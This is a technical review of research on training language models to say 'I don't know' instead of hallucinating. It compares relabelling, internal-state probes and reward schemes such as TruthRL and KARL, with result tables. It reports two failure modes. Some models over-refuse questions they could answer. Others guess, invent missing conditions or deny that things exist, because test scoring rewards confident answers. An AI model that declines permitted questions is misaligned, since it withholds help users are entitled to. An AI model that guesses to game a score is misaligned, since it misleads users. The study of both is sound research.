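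Borderline questions pose a second difficulty. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal states for questions with opposite labels and found many pairs that were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They call this static conflict. The model has little basis for separating such pairs, and training then favours refusals because they all use the same words, while answers differ. Suppose 40% of a group of questions that look alike to the model are labelled "I don't know". The best clone gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 among possible answers. Unless one answer has a probability above 0.4, "I don't know" is the most probable reply, and a model set to give its most probable reply declines every question in the group.

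Labels also go out of date during training. A model that has practised answering may recall facts it missed when the developer tested it, but it is still trained to decline those questions. To measure this dynamic conflict, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then tested it again. On MMLU, the model improved on 63–69% of the questions it had initially done badly on, depending on how many examples they used. On TriviaQA, it improved on 12–23%.

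The MMLU figure probably overstates the problem. An improvement of any size counts, and correctness on MMLU is the probability the model gives to the right letter, which shifts at least slightly on nearly every question, so random drift alone would raise it on about half of them. On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so a question the model had always missed improves only if a right answer appears. The lower TriviaQA range is therefore better evidence that some labels become obsolete.

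Even perfect labels would suit only one model, so a developer has to make new ones for each base model, as with filtering.

### Cleaning the labels

Zhu and colleagues' fix, CRaFT, discards the examples most likely to conflict. It first runs the short practice training just described and removes questions that the model initially got wrong but did better on afterwards. It then measures the model's certainty, which for open questions is how similar its ten replies are to one another. It keeps the questions the model got right with the most certainty and those it got wrong with the least, and labels the wrongly answered ones "I don't know".

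The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B as percentages of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

| Method | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Training on the original answers | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
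| Plain relabelling | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

CRaFT reduces errors, but it is hard to call it a cure for over-abstention. It gave fewer right answers than plain relabelling in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four sets of questions. On MMLU, Llama 3 lost 10.6 points of right answers and 12.0 points of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues judge the methods by a combined score that simplifies to

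score = R − W × (R₀ / W₀)

where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ the shares before it. For Llama 3 on MMLU, R₀/W₀ is about 2, so removing one wrong answer compensates for losing two right ones. On this scale, CRaFT scores 34.0 and plain relabelling 20.4. A user who minded wrong answers less would rank them the other way round.

On TriviaQA, training on the original answers, with no refusals in the data, lowered the share of right answers from 66.8% to 55.0%. More than half of the loss of right answers seen after training with "I don't know" labels therefore also occurs without them. Compared with only telling the model that it may decline, plain relabelling lowered the share of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 8.5 points.

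An and colleagues take the labels from the model's internal state. A question that the model got right by luck, or got wrong because of its formatting, has a misleading label, but the state behind it may still resemble that of other unknown or known questions. They train a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to separate those the model answered correctly from those it didn't. The probe defines a boundary in the space of internal states, and the signed distance of a question's state x from that boundary is

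d(x) = (wᵀx + b) / ‖w‖

with w and b learned from the data. A large positive distance means that the model very probably knows the answer, and a large negative one that it very probably doesn't. The method, GeoDe, then sorts a fresh set of questions by distance, keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary, and writes "I don't know" for those on the negative side.

The results below are for Llama 3 8B, trained only on TriviaQA and using its state at the last token of the question. The score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers questions it originally knew the answers to with how well it declines to answer the rest.

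| Labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From right and wrong answers | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| From the probe | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| From the probe, clearest quarter only (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

Discarding the doubtful questions helped on all four sets. With Qwen3 8B, GeoDe also beat labels based on right and wrong answers on every set, though by less than a point on SciQ and SimpleQA. Outside the training set, models still declined too many questions they could answer. On Natural Questions, the part of the score for answering known questions was 54.0 after GeoDe, compared with 61.4 for a Llama 3 model that had only been told it could decline.

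GeoDe comes close to training a model to follow its own signal of what it knows. The five-step argument assumes the model has this signal. The signal is less reliable for familiar names, so under GeoDe some questions the model can't answer will keep their reference answers.

Another fix is to give the model a dedicated token for "I don't know". Cohen and colleagues (2024) added one to the vocabulary, along with a training objective that moves probability towards it when the model is uncertain, as An and colleagues summarise it. The target for a borderline question could then be split between the right answer and the token, for example 70% and 30%. The token's probability is also easier to read as a measure of doubt than the many ways of writing that one isn't sure.

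### Questions unlike the training data

Finding out whether any of these methods teaches caution in general requires testing models on other kinds of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with many sorts of unanswerable question, including ones with false premises, missing context or answers that nobody knows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that current models abstain poorly and that fine-tuning can even make them worse at it. Most of these questions differ from the one about Benedict, which has an answer that the model happens to lack. A model can often recognise a false premise or an unanswerable question from the wording, so it could learn to decline such questions without assessing what it knows.

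Luo and colleagues used the same categories to trace abstention back to individual training examples in four open models of one to seven billion parameters. They collected 300 questions that a model should decline, and estimated the influence of each fine-tuning example z with a standard formula:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L is the loss on the example, f is the average log-probability of suitable refusals to the 300 questions, and H is the curvature of the training loss around the current weights θ. A positive value predicts that giving the example slightly more weight would make refusals more likely. In one example with a negative value, a user asked whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know?" The target reply described their atmospheric and thematic similarities.

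The researchers then changed 2.5% of the training data, chosen from the most influential examples, and retrained each model. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies in those examples as refusals made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models decline fewer. Both changes had larger effects than rewriting random examples in the same way.

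This supports the earlier point that removing bad examples does not teach caution. Deletion left 97.5% of the data unchanged, so its weak effect is not good evidence that confident answers are harmless.

The improvement was largest for false premises and for questions whose answer nobody knows, and much smaller for subjective and underspecified questions. The first two types made up most of the 300 targets. Luo and colleagues present this narrowness as a sign that the method is precise, but it is a limitation for a developer who wants a model to admit ignorance more generally. When they applied the method to harmful requests, models also refused more harmless ones. In the worst case, one seven-billion-parameter model's score on a test of harmless prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

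*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers exist but which the models have had no chance to learn. The questions are about Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new items. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 are about things the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. In the main setting, the model receives five passages retrieved from older wiki pages and can also use its own knowledge, so this is not closed-book question answering.

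Three of the models that Thakur and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model its developers started from, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. The other two, including Abstain-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, also declined more unanswerable questions and attempted fewer answerable ones. When Thakur and colleagues plotted the two rates for all the models, they found that fine-tuning had moved these three along the existing trade-off instead of improving on it.

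Part of Trust-Align's reluctance may come from its training, which rewarded answering only from supplied documents. That can't explain most of it, because the retrieved passages included the right one for 91% of the answerable questions. The trade-off between abstaining and answering can also be smaller. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without special abstention training, declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones. Size alone doesn't produce this result, because across 20 open models, larger ones answered more accurately but were not significantly better at abstaining.

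When the models had no retrieved passages, which is closer to the Benedict case, they admitted ignorance on only 17% of the unanswerable questions on average. In another 32% of their replies, they denied that the thing existed. Even with passages available, Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide no protection. The model apparently detected that the name was unfamiliar, but it falsely denied that the item existed instead of saying that it lacked information. A training set that contrasts only "I don't know" with right answers has no example that corrects this error.

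### Reading abstention from a frozen model

A developer can also leave the weights alone and decide from outside whether to show the user an answer. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared this directly with training. Their task was to judge whether a supplied passage contains the answer to a question. They averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B over passages that did, subtracted the average over passages that didn't, and used the difference as a fixed direction d. For a new question with internal state h, the score is

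s = dᵀh

and the system abstains if s falls below a threshold. They also trained two add-ons to make the same judgement. One is LoRA, a small set of extra weights, and the other is a small network that edits the model's internal state. They measured accuracy on four sets of questions, first on the set that had supplied the training examples and then on the others:

| Method | Same set | Other sets |
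|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained state editor | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained LoRA weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The trained versions did clearly better than simply asking the model on their own question set, but worse on new ones, as would be expected if they had learned features of that set along with the judgement itself. Three other models showed the same reversal. On new sets, their trained versions dropped 13 to 25 points, while the fixed direction dropped two to three.

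The comparison gives the fixed direction an advantage, because the researchers moved its threshold to the median score on each new set. The median works well there because exactly half of the passages contained the answer. The trained versions got no such adjustment, so some of their loss may come from a misplaced threshold. Real users don't ask answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers, so a developer would have to set the threshold some other way.

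Leaving the model frozen avoids several of the faults described above. The weights don't change, so the labels behind the direction can't go out of date, and the model isn't trained to copy refusals. A developer can use a strict threshold for medical questions and a loose one for quizzes without training twice. But checking a passage, where all the evidence is in the prompt, is easier than checking memory. P(IK), the trained predictor of whether a model can answer from memory, was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

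The nearest closed-book comparison, from *R-Tuning*, suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues had an ordinarily fine-tuned model answer each test question ten times and measured its confidence by the share of replies that agreed. R-Tuning-U, which builds the same kind of uncertainty into training, ranked answers better in all 12 comparisons. However, ten replies give only a coarse measure of confidence, and they came from a model already trained to answer everything. A fairer test for questions like the one about Benedict would compare relabelling with reading the base model's internal state before fine-tuning, on kinds of fact that neither method had seen.

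## Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

Reinforcement learning can penalise a model's own guesses, so it seems able to correct the habit of guessing that behaviour cloning teaches. That depends on the reward for "I don't know" and on whether the model ever gives that answer during training.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

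p − w(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > w/(1 + w)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 50% with a penalty of 1 and to zero with no penalty, where any guess that might be right is better than abstaining.

In the four-county example, the model's best answer is Hubbard, which is right 40% of the time. Naming Hubbard scores an average of 0.4 points if wrong answers carry no penalty, −0.2 if the penalty is 1 point, and −1.4 if it is 3 points. Abstaining becomes the better policy when the penalty exceeds two thirds of a point.

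If a right answer scores a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (b − c)/(a − c). Kang and colleagues' scores of 2, 0 and −3 give a threshold of 60%. When they scored abstentions at −3 as well, the threshold fell to zero. A penalty for wrong answers therefore doesn't discourage guessing if "I don't know" carries the same penalty.

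The rule also assumes that the model can estimate p for each question. Otherwise it could only compare the threshold with its average accuracy, so it would answer every question or none.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues use the case of w = 0 to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. They prove that when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Most tests of language models are scored this way.

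Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 and the first 60, although the second has given 30 false answers. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses. If each false answer lost a point, the second model would score 40 and the first would still score 60.

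Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its grading guide, an abstention may still score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want the existing tests to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for w. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. Some national exams in India also penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

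Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test matters because the right balance between caution and completeness differs between uses. A single model could then, in principle, score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, whereas with a hidden penalty, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a less cautious model under another.

The argument has gaps. The proof concerns a test-taker that maximises its score, but a leaderboard affects a model only through what developers choose to train and release. Kalai and colleagues did not test this effect by changing a leaderboard and observing what happened to the models. A model can also learn to guess from curated answers alone, without being scored. Penalising wrong answers isn't always appropriate, either. When a programmer's tests reject faulty code at once, a failed attempt does little harm, and it is reasonable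 to score it like an abstention.

The paper concedes that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, since errors differ in seriousness and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. In practice, a model must also be able to change its behaviour when the stated target changes. Later work on abstention, discussed below, suggests that this is hard for trained models.

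### Human feedback and InstructGPT

Critics of the idea that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination usually cite InstructGPT as an early counterexample. They say its SFT version made things up less often than the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The closed-domain hallucination rates given earlier can't settle this, because they compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, which had neither kind of fine-tuning. Even if the critics are right about closed-domain tasks, those tasks don't test recall from memory.

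Ouyang and colleagues compared the versions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, many of which invite a common myth as the answer. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers used an ordinary prompt and one that also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Other models, trained for the purpose, graded the answers, counting replies such as "I have no comment" as true but not informative.

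| Model | True, ordinary prompt | True and informative, ordinary prompt | True, told to decline | True and informative, told to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| SFT | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| SFT, then RL | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| SFT, then RL mixed with pre-training text (InstructGPT) | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was a large improvement over the SFT model. With permission to decline, InstructGPT did worse, answering falsely 39% of the time compared with 15% for the SFT model, mostly because the SFT model gave so many uninformative replies. But the version trained by reinforcement learning without the extra pre-training text answered falsely only 6% of the time, so the results don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models less truthful. They also show that the SFT model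 could still decline when told to, even after being trained to copy demonstrators. Since many of the questions test misconceptions, the results are better evidence about copied errors than about missing facts.

The reward in this training predicted what human raters would prefer, and raters cared about other things besides truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models learn this preference. If confident prose earns a bonus of b points whether or not it is true, the threshold for answering falls to (w − b)/(1 + w). With a penalty of 1 and a bonus of half a point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right.

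Rewards can also favour hedging over answering. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. The model also failed to match its doubt to the question. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, but when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

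Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as a grader may accept a wrong answer that sounds right. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model gains by answering whenever it is more than 44% likely to be right, compared with 50% under an error-free grader. This shift is small, but training can increase it by favouring the wrong answers the grader tends to accept.

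### Feedback about what the model knows

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, replaced the raters' preferences with a record of what the model could do. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, samples several answers to each question and compares them with the right one. From the results it makes a pair of replies, one preferred to the other:

- If every answer was right, it prefers a right answer to a refusal.
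- If some were right, it prefers a right answer to a wrong one.
- If none was right, it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer.

The pairs train a reward model, which then scores the language model's replies during reinforcement learning. For questions without an answer key, the method ranks an answer above a refusal if more than half of the samples agree, and below it if fewer do. Like the entropy version of R-Tuning, this rule treats a wrong answer as knowledge if the model gives it consistently.

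Xu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already been trained with human feedback. On arithmetic questions like those used in the method's training, the model answered 32% correctly and 12% incorrectly, and declined 56%. With ordinary training on human preferences instead, it answered 27% correctly and 41% incorrectly. The benefit was smaller on school mathematics problems, for which training had used no answer keys. The model answered 17% correctly and 40% incorrectly, compared with 10% and 36% for a copy without the method's training that was given a cautious system prompt.

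Surprisingly, a simple score of 1, 0 and −1 did worse than the learned reward model, with 28% right and 32% wrong on arithmetic, although an exact score should be harder to beat. Later studies with other models and a different training algorithm got much better results from the simple score, so the poor result may be due to how this study applied it. Arithmetic also differs from recalling facts because it follows a procedure, and a model may judge how hard a sum is from the length of the numbers. A question about which county a hamlet is in gives no similar clue to its difficulty.

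### Three scores instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same score of 1, 0 and −1, which puts the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last column shows, out of the questions the model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

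| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Knowledge feedback | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 46% |
| RL, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
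| RL, three scores (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

The SFT row closely fits the argument about copying. The original chat model declined about 15% of the questions, and after SFT on reference answers it declined none. Wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points. About two thirds of that rise corresponds to the drop in abstentions, and the rest to a drop in right answers.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward removed abstention just as completely, even though the model wasn't imitating example answers. It also raised accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would show an improvement. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. TruthRL used the same algorithm but scored "I don't know" differently. It gave 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong version, and about six fewer right ones.

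Reinforcement learning with three scores also did better than relabelling. With Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods gave similar shares of wrong answers (12.9% for TruthRL and 11.3% for R-Tuning), but TruthRL got 18.6% right and R-Tuning got 9.8%. Part of this difference may come from the labels, because Wei and colleagues wrote "I don't know" only for questions the model had missed in all 256 attempts.

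The study's best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test with retrieved documents. On the same questions without documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and right answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%.

### Why a larger penalty may change little

The rule above implies that a developer could make a model more or less cautious by changing the score for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, training TruthRL models with abstention scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 47%, 51% and 52% of the questions. Across three models and three sets of questions, the answer rate varied by less than five points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the model answered less often as the score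 for abstaining fell, when it should have answered more often.

The training algorithm offers a partial explanation. TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question and scores each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose a group contains only two replies, an answer and an abstention. If the answer is wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the answer gets −1, whether abstaining scores 0.5, 0 or −0.5. If the answer is right, the signs reverse. With any of these three scores, training therefore favours abstaining when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

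In larger groups, the exact score matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If it contains just two of these, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference between their rewards. A rule derived for a perfect optimiser can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in an actual training run.

### The abstention trap

The same algorithm can train a model to decline every question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the groups of replies that models produced early in training. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Each of these groups makes abstention more likely, even if abstaining earns only slightly more reward than a wrong answer. If the model starts to decline every question, all the replies in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero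 and learning stops before the model finds answers it could have reached with more practice.

KARL avoids this by making the reward depend on whether any reply in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, KARL uses this reward for part of the data and a plain right-or-wrong reward for the rest. Under the plain reward, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, so the model can practise recalling facts before it learns to abstain. In the second stage, KARL uses the group-dependent reward for all the data.

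The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns show points per hundred questions under the scoring rule from the start of this section.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −20.0 | −140.0 |
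| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| RL, right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The best method depends on how heavily a user penalises wrong answers. With no penalty, right-or-wrong training scores highest by a wide margin. KARL does best at a penalty of 1 and TruthRL at a penalty of 3, though TruthRL then scores barely above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. None of these models was trained with a penalty of 3, but the experiment with different abstention scores gives little reason to expect that doing so would help much.

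KARL encourages models to answer because it counts a question as known if even one reply is right, and then penalises declining as much as a wrong answer. If a model answers a question eight times, with a 9% chance of being right each time, the chance of at least one right answer is just over half. KARL will therefore often train the model to answer a question that it nearly always gets wrong.

Training by reward carried over to new kinds of question better than relabelling did. All the models had trained on Natural Questions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, R-Tuning, which uses relabelling, declined 88% of the questions and got 10% right, compared with 82% for the original model. Of the two models trained by reward, TruthRL declined 18% and got 72% right, and KARL declined 9% and got 80% right. R-Tuning had apparently learned to decline most questions in an unfamiliar format, while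 the other two could still identify questions they were able to answer.

### A reward needs something to reward

Reinforcement learning can only score replies the model produces. Suppose SFT has left a model with a one in 10,000 chance of writing "I don't know", and training samples eight replies per question. Only about one question in 1,250 will then get an abstention, so even a large reward for abstaining will rarely apply. Developers therefore often begin with a round of SFT that includes abstentions, as Kang and colleagues did, so that the model learns to write "I don't know" by imitation before reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

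In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested how much this first stage contributes. They studied questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as a request for x² + y in a problem that never defines y. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then continued with reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, with another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing.

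| Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with a correct explanation | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| RL only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| SFT, then RL (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

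Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to decline, which the original model already did 9% of the time, but not to give correct explanations, which the original model almost never did. This is consistent with rewards mainly strengthening behaviour that a model already shows, and it suggests that SFT is needed first only when abstention is very rare.

The last row illustrates what Song and colleagues (2025) named the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning. According to Liang and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning invent missing conditions to complete an answer. Trained without unanswerable questions, the Qwen model was ten points more accurate than Abstain-R1 on answerable questions but almost never declined to answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer that version. This problem arises when every question in the training data has an answer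 and every abstention counts as a failure. The other rows show that including unanswerable questions avoids most of it.

But Abstain-R1 would not help with the Benedict question, because its reward depends on whether a question can be answered, not on whether the model knows the answer. The Benedict question is answerable, and for such questions the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A model that lacked the fact would therefore score higher by guessing. Liang and colleagues added the penalty on abstaining because without it the model declined 36% of the answerable questions.

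### Leaving the decision outside the model

Zhang and colleagues question whether a model needs to learn to abstain. Their method, TAPS, trains a model only to be accurate, using a right-or-wrong reward. A separate estimator then rates each answer, and the system withholds any answer rated below a threshold that the developer can change at any time. The best estimator overall was a probe on the model's internal state, refitted after training.

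To compare this fairly with TruthRL, they fixed the answer rate. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets nearly all of them right isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with more errors, because the second might do as well on its most confident 5%. At a given answer rate, the number of errors left is

errors before − net errors corrected − wrong answers withheld

For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. A method makes the model decline 40 questions, 34 of which it would have got wrong, and make three fewer errors on the other 60. The model then gets 13 of its 60 answers wrong, or 22%. Abstaining alone would have left 16 errors, or 27%.

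TruthRL's advantage came mainly from giving more right answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also provide. It was only about as good at choosing which questions to decline as an estimator based on how much the starting model's repeated answers differed in meaning. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model had got 84% wrong, compared with 85% for the estimator.

The next table gives the error rate on answered questions, averaged over three models and three sets of closed-book questions. Each column holds the answer rate at that of the method named in its heading.

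| Method | At R-Tuning's answer rate | At TruthRL's answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| The named method | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Starting model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| TAPS with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% |

The first column provides much of the closed-book comparison that was missing for relabelling. Reading confidence from a model that had not been trained on "I don't know" labels left fewer errors than training the model on them. The starting models were chat models that had already been through SFT, so this still isn't a test on a base model.

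TAPS has a narrower advantage over TruthRL. Over all three abstention scores, TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and the average difference was 1.5 points. All of that difference came from Qwen3 8B, the one reasoning model, where TAPS was 5 points better. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The clearer benefit of TAPS is that a developer can set any answer rate without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues also cite work showing that developers struggle to change a trained model's answer rate through the prompt, which confidence targets in tests would require.

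Under TAPS, the model still guesses. Accuracy training removes whatever abstention the model had, and the model still names a county for every hamlet. The filter only hides most of the bad guesses from the user, so anyone who ran the model without it would get all of them. Training can also make the model's own signs of uncertainty less reliable, as happened with Llama when the estimator did not use a probe.

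### Reading the rates of deployed models

A company that reports only accuracy leaves out how often its model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In the TruthRL experiment, the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward was the most accurate, but it gave a false answer to every question it didn't get right. A useful report gives at least the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly. The second number isn't enough by itself, because a model can lower it by declining questions it could answer correctly.

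A more accurate model can be worse at abstaining. Liang and colleagues tested two older, openly released models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, on a multiple-choice set called Abstain-QA. R1, which learned to reason by being rewarded for correct final answers, got 83% of the answerable questions right, compared with 78% for V3. But it declined to answer only 9% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 31% for V3.

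Such a difference may not be the effect of one training stage, because a finished model's rates depend on everything its developer did. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT twice and reinforcement learning twice. A system prompt, a search tool or a hidden filter can also change a commercial assistant's rates without any change to its weights. The rate of false answers in a finished model therefore doesn't show whether SFT did harm. If the rate is low, later rewards may have repaired the harm, and a high rate may have other causes.

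The TruthRL and KARL experiments have a similar limit. Both started from finished chat models with a long training history, so they show that a suitable reward can reduce guessing, but not how much of that guessing came from copying. To find out, researchers could apply the same reinforcement learning to two copies of one base model, one fine-tuned on known answers and the other on unknown ones. If both copies then declined the same questions, the reward would have undone the effect of fine-tuning on unknown answers.
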